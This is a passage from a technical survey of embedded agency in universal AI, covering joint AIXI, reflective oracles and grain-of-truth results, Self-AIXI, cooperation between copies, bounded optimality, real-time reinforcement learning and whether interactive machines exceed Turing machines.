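Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world by giving up separate actions and observations. A less drastic approach keeps the interaction loop and changes what the agent predicts. AIXI predicts observations and rewards, and treats its actions as inputs it is free to choose. Several newer agents also predict their own actions, so they learn about their own behaviour as well as their environment.

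### A world with AIXI in it

The known results about how well AIXI learns depend on the *realisability assumption*, that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so the assumption fails in any world that runs AIXI, whether as the agent or as its opponent in chess. Adding such worlds to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the best agent for the larger set would usually be harder to compute than anything in it, and worlds containing that agent would then be missing.

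Game theorists ran into the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game endlessly and don't initially know each other's strategies. They assumed that each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that the player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others really use. They proved that rational players will then come close to playing a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

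*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how fragile this condition is. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player, say, 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. One family of strategies has the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". A player who expects an opponent from this family does best with a strategy from the same family, so two such players can have true beliefs about each other. If the family is extended to include tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the family, and the players' beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth. For more than twenty years, researchers knew only toy examples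 that met the condition.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make an agent predict itself is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* listed this as an idea to explore, and Wyeth and Hutter developed it in 2025 as *joint AIXI*. Each program in the mixture has to produce the actions as well as the observations and rewards, so a program loses weight whenever it fails to predict the agent's action.

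The agent's actions thus become evidence about the world. Suppose the building is on fire in most of the programs in which the agent runs for the door. When joint AIXI considers running, it raises its estimate of the probability of a fire. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. Its rival, *causal decision theory*, recommends the action with the best effects and ignores what the choice might reveal.

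Joint AIXI's actions are not drawn from its own mixture of programs, so realisability still fails. Because there is no useful guarantee about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They tested the agent's predictions in an extremely simple environment, where the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward.

AIXI learns this environment easily. Its mixture contains a short program that returns whatever it receives and so always predicts the reward correctly. This keeps the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of rewards above a fixed positive amount. For joint AIXI, however, some infinite sequence of actions makes the corresponding probability fall to zero. Along this sequence, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will copy the action.

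Choosing actions by coin toss would not cause this failure, because the mixture includes the hypothesis that the actions are random and the rewards copy them. The harmful sequence has to exploit weaknesses of this particular predictor, and no program can generate it.

A small change to the predictor, called *normalising*, restores learning in many environments. As in AIXI's mixture, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, so normalising divides each one by their total. For example, probabilities of 0.60 for a reward of 1 and 0.02 for a reward of 0 become about 0.97 and 0.03. Wyeth and Hutter proved that after this change, the probability of the correct next observation and reward approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question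 is open.

Normalising has a drawback for an agent that is supposed to understand its place in the world. It removes the shortfall in total probability that could represent the agent's chance of dying, so a normalised predictor always predicts another observation.

The negative theorem also does not prove that joint AIXI behaves badly, because in practice the agent would choose its own actions and, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, may never produce the adversarial sequence. Nobody knows whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

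### Reflective oracles

Another approach makes the agent and its hypotheses equally powerful. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a Turing machine can consult, and it may answer questions that no ordinary machine could. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may give either answer or choose at random.

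Allowing random answers prevents a paradox like the one that makes the halting problem unsolvable. The paradox would otherwise arise if M queried whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then 0, so the oracle should have answered no.
- If the oracle always answers no, M always outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered yes.
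- If the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 half the time. The probability is exactly ½, so a random answer is allowed.

No other proportion works. For example, if an oracle answered yes 70% of the time, M would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the rules would then require the oracle to answer no every time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once.

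An agent can use such an oracle to make a decision with one question. In one of their examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75, it describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

```
(value of action 1  −  value of action 0  +  1) / 2   =   (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2   =   0.375
```

and asks whether this probability is greater than ½. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. Nobody needs an oracle for this sum, but the same question still works when the payoffs depend on other agents who are asking the oracle about this one. If the agents tried to simulate each other instead, the simulations would never end.

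In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, whichever player was going to lose would switch, so no pair of predictions would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, each player's two options have equal value, and the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. These agents treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, whereas game theory normally starts from a list of players.

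*Reflective AIXI*'s hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle. It is also such a machine, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains it, and realisability no longer fails automatically.

The original proof showed that reflective oracles exist without giving a way to find one. Leike and colleagues then constructed one that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of its answers that eventually settle. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k it has a table of approximate answers to the first k questions, and it runs the machines those questions are about for k steps to see whether their outputs contradict the table. If they do, it tries another table. One can stop the procedure at any time and use its current answers. The original AIXI lacks even this kind of approximation, which is the main reason Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective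 AIXI.

A reflective oracle is not computable, but it is weaker than a device that solves the halting problem. It has to give definite answers about what a machine is likely to output, but if the machine may run forever, the oracle can divide the probability of never halting between the possible outputs in any proportion.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a large set of strategies, which includes every computable strategy and the best responses to uncertainty about the whole set. Players who know the rules of a repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, a purely rational player may consider exploration too dangerous, so the proof for that case uses players who explore by Thompson sampling.

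All the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The random play in Matching Pennies also requires each player's two actions to have exactly equal value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs would almost always break this tie, and rational players would then stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games excludes such arbitrary amounts. The oracle can also make a tie exact, because its treatment of machines that never halt affects the players' beliefs. This answers the objection mathematically, but it gives little reason to expect exact ties for physical agents, whose beliefs have limited precision.

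### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) draws its approach to self-prediction from practical systems. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible moves, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search recommends. The network reduces the computation needed for later searches. AIXI plans the rest of its life from scratch in every cycle. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, replaces almost all of this planning with learning.

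Like AIXI, a self-predicting agent has a mixture of possible environments, but it also has a mixture of policies that it might be following. It updates the second mixture by observing its own actions, much as it would learn about another agent. For each action, it estimates the reward it will get if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as its model of itself predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

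The agent chooses an action that is, by its own estimates, at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. The action becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns the improvement and the next choice can build on it. Catt and colleagues also compared simple computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three test environments and equally well in two others.

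Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof makes two large assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's mixture of policies includes its own policy, which is realisability applied to the agent itself. Their paper gave no example of such a mixture, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one with a reflective oracle. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it would not fall much further short of the best possible play after an action it normally avoids than after its usual actions.

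Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called *Sink or swim* in which the condition fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0, and that Self-AIXI gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water. Jumping is then worth 0.4, so it stays. If it jumped, it would swim, because swimming is then clearly better than sinking, but while it stays it may never learn this.

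AIXI would jump, because its formula assumes that it will make the best choice in every later cycle. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with almost complete trust in itself will do nearly as well as one that plans ahead, but later added a note that the theorem is broken as stated.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the questionable assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. If it has two possible actions and picks one at random in a tenth of all cycles, it takes each action at least one time in 20, and any particular series of three actions at least one time in 8,000. As its predictions of its usual behaviour become accurate, its predictions for these rare series must become accurate too. Kim and Lee proved that in the long run, such an agent's expected reward stays within a small margin of the best possible. They still assume realisability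 for both the environment and the agent's own policy.

Like Lattimore's BayesExp, this agent explores even where there are traps. If a fatal action is always available, the agent will eventually take it. The repair therefore suits the swimmer better than a robot beside a cliff, where a mistake can be fatal. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard than long-run optimality in the true environment, partly because earlier work showed that agents meeting strict versions of long-run optimality are certain to die.

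Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, an agent that directly predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of future cycles if it takes a given action. It bases these predictions on what it collected after similar histories, without explicitly modelling its environment. Its future reward depends on its own later choices, which depend on its predictions, so AIQI also needs a grain of truth. A reflective oracle again provides one. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, and AIQI has to come within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem allows exploration in at most one cycle in 2,000.

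AIQI learns only from its own behaviour. If it had to learn from another agent's records, it would choose the actions that worked best for that agent, which may not be best for AIQI. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such records if some single policy could do so in every environment under consideration.

### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to several agents. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which includes the agent's own policy and an environment that may contain other agents. Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment, whereas an agent with beliefs about universes can use what it learns about itself to predict others, and vice versa. This helps when the others resemble it, perhaps because they are copies of the same AI model or have learned to solve the same task.

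A prior that favours short programs also favours such resemblances. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent. Describing both agents in a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, since one description can serve twice, whereas describing the agent and a particular unrelated agent of the same complexity takes about 2,000. The paper proves that under a universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

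The effect on behaviour is clearest when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that regards the other player's choice as independent of its own should defect, because defecting pays 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the agent instead thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that knows it is playing an exact copy expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

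This reasoning is evidential, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, but the two tend to choose alike. It resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues warned about, except that in their example the model's choice of box carried no information about the prize. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions of events become accurate, so it should stop relying on false connections between its usual actions and the world. That accuracy need not extend to its beliefs about actions it never takes.

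The same gap limits the paper's main theorem on cooperation. The paper proves that its agents approach a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, a stable situation in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium* proper, each does the best it can given how similar the agents really are. Two agents that wrongly expect cooperation to go unreturned might defect for ever and never see evidence that they are wrong. These agents can therefore cooperate in cases where ordinary game theory rules it out, but they are not guaranteed to.

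The paper uses reflective oracles to construct universal versions of these agents, so that each agent's hypotheses include universes in which the others reason about it in the same way. Their predictions of each other are consistent at every level of "I predict that you predict that I predict". The paper presents its agents as a theoretical model of AI systems that predict actions and observations together, but real systems have neither unlimited computing power nor a reflective oracle.

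### Damaged actions and perfect calculations

An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't have to assume that it will control its later actions. Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* looks one step ahead and uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions along with everything else. It can learn that it tends to misbehave in those rooms and take this into account before it enters. The drawback, as in *Sink or swim*, is that doubt about its own future behaviour can also keep the agent out of water that it could safely cross.

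Even this agent represents only part of the damage. In Wyeth's model, the agent calculates the best action perfectly, and the radiation may then replace that action with another. The radiation cannot affect the calculation itself, whereas in a physical computer it could erase the agent's memory of its history or change the weights of its hypotheses.

The heat produced by computation raises a similar difficulty. Wyeth thinks the Heating Up game is a poor objection to AIXI, because a practical approximation that controlled its own computations would learn how they affect the temperature. That is a reasonable defence of the approximation, but the formal agents do not control their computations. Their formulas specify the whole calculation, so they cannot save the prizes by computing less.

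Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's resources would never need a calculator or a notepad, so the theory can't explain when to use one. He separates this problem from the question of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act inside its world, which he hopes is easier. But any agent inside a universe with limited computing power is itself limited, so he concedes that the result might be a "theory of nothing". One could instead study agents with increasing computing power and see what their behaviour approaches, though the answer might depend on how fast an agent's power grows compared with that of the world around it.

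## Time and input during a computation

An agent's lack of computing power matters only if something else happens while it computes. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment take turns, so nothing else happens while the agent computes. A related simplification in Turing's original machine is that all of its input is on the tape before it starts.

### An environment that waits

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that exchange symbols through two shared tapes. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so one always waits while the other computes.

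Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, compare this to two machines in different universes, each with its own time. The agent cannot tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce the latest observation, and it incurs no penalty for being slow itself.

Hutter deliberately separated learning from computing time, and he considers this one of the key insights behind the theory. His example is the RSA cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message using a large public number, but decrypting it requires that number's two prime factors. AIXI would need only a few cycles of interaction to learn the task, because the public number determines the primes and a very short program can find them by trying every possibility. For a large enough number, however, this program would run for longer than the universe has existed.

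A turn-taking model suits chess without a clock, because the position doesn't change while a player thinks. But in a real system, it takes time to observe, compute and apply an action, and *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that the world may change in the meantime. Turn-taking can represent simultaneous moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, if the environment chooses its move without using the agent's latest action, but the model still doesn't penalise an agent for taking a long time to choose.

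### Agents and environments that step together

Zimmermann and colleagues replace both Turing machines with *Moore machines*, which are finite-state machines that never halt. Each state has a fixed output, and a table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. Each machine's output at one step is the other's input at the next. Both machines change state at every step, without waiting for each other.

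The agent can still do a long calculation over many states, but it produces an output in each state, and the environment responds to that output. For example, if a robot crossing a road needs five steps to work out that a car is coming, the car keeps moving during those steps while the robot either keeps walking or stands still.

This lets Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish adaptation from self-improvement. They define adaptation as using past observations to find a better action for the same situation, and self-improvement as finding the same action more quickly. Cutting the robot's thinking time from five steps to one doesn't change its score under turn-taking, but it could save the robot when agent and environment step together.

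They also define a generally capable agent without using a universal prior. A tester chooses a family of agents, a family of environments and a rule S(A, E) that scores each agent in each environment. An agent's *loss* in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the family gets there. A *Gödel agent* is one whose largest loss is as small as possible:

```
L(A, E)       =   max S(A′, E)  −  S(A, E)
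                   A′

Gödel agent   =   arg min   max  L(A, E)
                     A       E
```

For example, suppose there are three agents and two environments:

| | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Losses | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 1 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 3 | 6 | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| Agent C | 8 | 4 | 2 and 2 | **2** |

Agent C is the Gödel agent, although it is the best agent in neither environment. The definition doesn't weight the environments, so it needs no reference machine. The result depends on which environments the tester includes, and a single unusual environment can determine it. If the tester adds a third environment in which A scores 9, B scores 5 and C scores 0, C's largest loss rises to 9 and A becomes the Gödel agent.

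Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 500 random environments of five states each to see how the smallest achievable loss depends on an agent's number of states. They assigned each environment state a random score from 0 to 10, and an agent's result was its average score over 100 steps. For each number of agent states from two to eight, they tried 100,000 random agents in every environment. The Gödel loss fell as the agents got more states, but each extra state helped less than the one before. The loss stayed between 5.4 and 6, so even the best agents fell far short in their worst environment.

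They call this result small and preliminary, and their sampling of agents may explain some of the levelling off. The simulation had six possible inputs and four possible outputs, which allows only 65,536 different two-state agents with a given start state, so 100,000 random draws include most of them. There are about 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents, so the draws almost certainly missed the best of those.

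To avoid an arbitrary cut-off in time, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring some agents by the probability that they avoid a disaster for ever. For example, an insurance company might start with a capital of 1 and collect premiums of 0.2 a month, while claims with an average size of 0.2 arrive every two months on average. Under standard assumptions about the randomness of claims, the probability that the company ever goes bankrupt is about 4%, so it would score about 0.96. Zimmermann and colleagues offer such goals as an addition to ordinary ones, since people usually want a company to do more than stay in business.

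### The best program for a given machine

An older proposal keeps the idea of an optimal agent but takes the computer into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better:

```
l_opt   =   arg max   V(l, M, E)
             l ∈ L_M
```

M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the average utility of running program l on M in these environments. The machine runs the program one time step at a time and acts at every step, though the action may be to do nothing. Orseau and Ring's measure builds on this idea.

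Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour computable if some program eventually gives the right outputs, and *feasible* for a machine if a program on that machine gives them on time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. Only finitely many programs fit on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal.

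Choosing a whole program lets the designer do the optimising before the agent starts. An agent that instead had to find the best amount of thinking for each decision would face a regress, because working out how much to think also takes time and can be harder than the decision itself.

Russell and Subramanian prove results for simple cases, such as a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. In one example, a program can use three procedures: the first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the best procedure that finishes in time, so it uses the second if the deadline is 6 seconds and the third if it is 8.

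Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment within 10 seconds, and that the machine can then give its best answer so far. Running only the third procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time in 30% of cases. Running all three from fastest to slowest is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so is running only the second. The program that gives the best answers when it has enough time is therefore not the best program to install.

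AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, also has a time limit, but it applies to the programs AIXItl chooses from, not to AIXItl itself. Before it starts, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs of at most *l* bits that are proven never to overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it gives every remaining program *t* steps to compute an action and an estimate of expected reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

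Hutter showed that AIXItl does at least as well, by his measure, as any program within these limits that has such a proof. But its computing time per cycle is of the order of 2^*l* × *t*. If the programs are up to 100 bits long and get one second each, a cycle takes about 4 × 10²² years, and the search for proofs beforehand takes longer still. AIXItl therefore matches or outperforms programs that compute for one second per cycle only if the environment pauses until its own, vastly longer computation finishes. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, its behaviour is not feasible on the machines that run those programs.

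Hutter also notes that AIXItl ignores a program that acts well if its claims have no short proof. AIXItl may also switch programs in every cycle, so each program must be able to continue plans that another began. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) looks for stronger agents, but it too counts steps of interaction rather than steps of computation.

Bounded optimality describes what a designer wants more accurately, but it gives little help in finding the program. Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer. Bounded optimality also does not measure intelligence, since the bounded-optimal program for a very small chip may be an ordinary thermostat, which is not intelligent. To compare agents on different machines, one still has to score what they achieve, which means choosing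 the environments and their probabilities.

### What thinking time costs

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulated environment that waits for each action. In 2019 Simon Ramstedt and Chris Pal proposed a real-time version in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose its next action, while its previous action takes effect. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues let the agent decide how long to think.

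Their agent plays Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris, which all keep running while it computes. It has a fast neural network that picks a move in about two milliseconds, and a slower search that looks ahead by simulating the game. At each decision, another small network chooses to search for one to four frames, and the fast network plays until the search ends. Each frame allows 32 simulations whatever the choice, so a longer search runs more simulations in total but gives its answer later.

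Muppidi and colleagues compared this agent with others that always search for the same number of frames. The scores are averages over 100 games:

| Game | Best fixed search time | Score with that time | Score when the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |

In Snake, the agent that never searched for more than one frame beat those that always searched for longer, even though longer searches find better moves when the game pauses during the search. Letting the agent choose its search time raised the score by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake and by 65% in Tetris. Choosing the time at random led to lower scores than any fixed time.

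In Pac-Man, the agent learned to react at once when a ghost was close and to search longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it learned to place pieces quickly on a nearly empty board and to search for longer when the board was crowded.

Muppidi and colleagues also tested two board games with clocks, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the board stays the same while a player thinks but each player has limited thinking time. In head-to-head games of Speed Hex, the adaptive agent's expected score was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the best fixed search time. The agent mostly chose the shortest search when its time allowance was small and searched deeply much more often when the allowance was large.

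Using the small network to decide how long to think avoids the regress that Russell and Subramanian describe, because the network is trained in advance and runs in a tiny fraction of the time a search takes.

The simulated games advanced by a set number of frames during each search. To check that this was realistic, Muppidi and colleagues ran the games on one graphics processor and the search on another at the same time. At nine frames a second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest of the three types of processor they tried missed its deadlines at the highest frame rates, so how well the same program performed could depend on the machine running it.

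These agents search with a perfect simulator of the game, so they can work out what their fast network will do during the search and plan from there. A robot has no such simulator of its surroundings. *RT-HCP* (2025) deals with robots that need several control steps to compute one action. A common remedy for delay is to expand the agent's description of the situation to include actions that have been chosen but have not yet taken effect. This helps when signals take time to travel, but *RT-HCP* finds it ineffective when the agent is slow to compute, because the robot then needs actions more often than the agent makes decisions.

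A neural network can act often but on old observations. If its layers work in parallel, like stations on an assembly line, it can produce a new action in the time one layer takes. But each action depends on an observation that has passed through every layer. With ten layers that take 10 milliseconds each, that observation is 100 milliseconds old, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved 1.4 metres in that time. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this lag with connections that let newer information skip some layers.

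### Whether interactive machines compute more

A standard Turing machine receives no input after it starts. In *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, Goldin and Wegner (2002) argue that machines that receive input while running can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

Goldin and Wegner's example is a car that has to drive itself home from work. If it received all its input before setting off, it would need a map of every pothole and grain of sand, a perfect weather forecast, and a prediction of what every pedestrian would do. They think that assuming anyone could compute people's actions in advance amounts to fatalism. With a camera, the car can respond to what the camera shows during the drive. A video of an earlier trip could not replace the camera, because the camera's view depends on how the car steers.

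*Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* gives a precise model, the *persistent Turing machine*, which performs an endless series of ordinary Turing-machine computations. Each computation begins with a new input and ends with an output, and the machine keeps the contents of its work tape from one computation to the next. For example, a machine that keeps a running total outputs 3, 7 and 10 when given the inputs 3, 4 and 3, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

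Goldin and Wegner call one class of machines more *expressive* than another if an observer can distinguish more kinds of behaviour in it. An observer who sees only the first exchange cannot distinguish the running-total machine from one that repeats its input, since both output 3 when given 3, but the second exchange shows the difference. By this standard, persistent machines are more expressive than machines that run once and stop.

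That result is correct, but it does not mean persistent machines compute anything new. The running total is an ordinary computable function of all the inputs so far. Likewise, an ordinary Turing machine can compute any computable policy in the interaction loop. Hutter's formalism already lets agents receive input as they go along, without a new kind of machine.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, show that a Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and work becomes a persistent Turing machine if only its halting rules are changed. Where it would have halted, the machine instead returns to its starting state and leaves the work tape as it is, so it reads the next input with its earlier results still available. Cockshott and Michaelson conclude that persistent Turing machines are a subclass of Turing machines rather than a new model of computation.

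They also imagine a computer that learns from a person at a keyboard while a paper tape records every keystroke. An identical computer that later reads the tape will go through the same states and give the same outputs. They point out that Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence described a computer that holds a conversation, and that he treated it as the same kind of machine he had described before.

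The paper tape is compatible with what Goldin and Wegner say about the video, although the two seem to conflict. A recording works as input only for a machine that acts just as the original did. If another program steers the car slightly to the left, the video no longer shows what is in front of the car. Cockshott and Michaelson show that only ordinary computation happens inside the machine, and Goldin and Wegner show a fact about the world the machine is in, namely that nobody could have supplied the input in advance.

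Goldin and Wegner also argue that interactive machines have uncountably many possible computations, too many to put in a numbered list, whereas Turing machines have only countably many. This is true, because there are uncountably many endless streams of input. But it is equally true of a machine that only repeats its input, so the number of possible computations reflects the variety of the inputs rather than the ability of the machine.

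Some formal models can do what no Turing machine can. *Beyond the Turing Limit* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2001) considers networks that run indefinitely while components join, leave and change in ways that nobody programmed. *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2002) models single organisms as simple machines called cognitive transducers, and a living system as a collection of them.

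The extra power of such a system can come from the machines supplied to it. Suppose someone keeps replacing a finite-state machine with a larger one, and the nth machine contains a table that says which of the first n programs halt. Each machine is finite and ordinary, but together their tables cover every case of the halting problem, so no Turing machine could generate the series. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that someone supplies the right machines and gives no way to find them.

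*Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* (2012) reports a proof of the boldest claim in this debate, that interaction machines with several components can recognise any set of strings. There are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so the machines for most of these sets cannot have a finite description, and nobody could write down their designs and build them.

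Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, starts from a theorem that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions on the natural numbers. Given any list of such functions that a machine produces, one can compute a function that differs from the nth function at n, so the list is incomplete. Ammon infers that a system open to its environment could go beyond any Turing machine fixed in advance. But a system that receives a new function from outside has not computed it in the usual sense. Ammon also quotes a reply by Prasse and Rittgen, who hold that interaction machines cannot compute any function that Turing machines cannot.

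In 1939 Turing defined machines that can get outside help by consulting an oracle, which reflective AIXI also uses. *Practical intractability* (2012) cites the logician Robert Soare's view that such machines describe online computing well, with the outside world as the oracle. The theory then describes what a machine can compute given certain answers, which separates the machine's contribution from the world's. The paper also objects that a model can describe a process better than a Turing machine does without computing anything more.

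Cockshott and Michaelson set two conditions for any model that is supposed to be more powerful than Turing's. The model should solve some problem that Turing machines provably cannot, and it should be possible to build without breaking the laws of physics or completing infinitely many steps. None of the interactive models meets both conditions.

They do concede one advantage of interaction, which is that it can supply new information. Suppose a computer has a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, about half a million, and a blank disk. If it receives no input, the information it can put on the disk or send out is limited to roughly what was on the chip, however long it runs. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the chip's program is already a short description of everything the machine will produce. A computer connected to a keyboard or a camera has no such limit. This matters for general intelligence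 because an agent needs a source of information about its particular world, and it cannot make up for the lack of one by thinking for longer.

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, accept that interaction and working in real time add no computable functions, but argue that models with these features can represent things that a plain Turing machine leaves out. They compare computable functions to bricks and interactive systems to houses. All kinds of brick may be equivalent for building, but it doesn't follow that all houses are equivalent. This is the most defensible version of Goldin and Wegner's claim, because it gives up the idea of a more powerful machine but keeps the point that knowing which functions a system can compute doesn't tell us whether it can drive a car home.

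### The control of a Turing machine as an agent

The debate treats the environment as something outside the Turing machine. Wells (1994), in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, instead proposes that the brain is like the machine's control, the part that applies its rules, and that parts of the environment are like the tape.

In terms of the interaction loop, the control is then the agent. It observes the symbol it scans, and acts by writing a symbol and moving one square. The tape is a very simple environment, since it only stores symbols and presents the one at the new position. There is no reward, so the model describes how an agent works but not what it is trying to achieve.

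Wells contrasts this with a more common picture that he finds in the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a complete Turing machine, tape included, with sense organs that print reports on the tape. On that view, all thinking happens inside the head, on symbols that stand for things outside. Wells argues that his own version is closer to Turing's, because Turing modelled his machine on a person writing on paper, which is outside the person's head.

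The arrangement lets a limited agent do more than it could alone. A finite-state machine that can only read from left to right cannot check whether a long formula has matching brackets, because the brackets may be nested too deeply for its fixed number of states to keep track of. If it can also write on the paper and go back, a few states are enough, because its marks serve as memory. It moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, moves left to the nearest open one, crosses that out too, and repeats. If no bracket remains at the end, they all matched.

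Wells also sees a similarity between how people move and how the control moves. A person going from one place to another has to pass through everything in between, just as the control has to pass over every square. Someone told to turn left at the traffic lights keeps walking until they see the lights, much as the control moves along the tape until it finds a particular symbol. In both cases, what happens next depends on the internal state as well as on what is in view. *Gibson's affordances and Turing's theory of computation* (Wells, 2002) uses such combinations of state and symbol to describe what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the properties of surroundings relative to an observer.

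Wells lists several difficulties, including that the control responds to its present state and the scanned symbol by fixed rules, which seems to leave no room for planning. Wells replies that a brain has so many possible states that its responses can depend on events from long ago, and that people may build internal descriptions of their own sequences of states, which would allow them to think about absent things. The second reply brings back some of the internal symbols that the hypothesis was meant to avoid.

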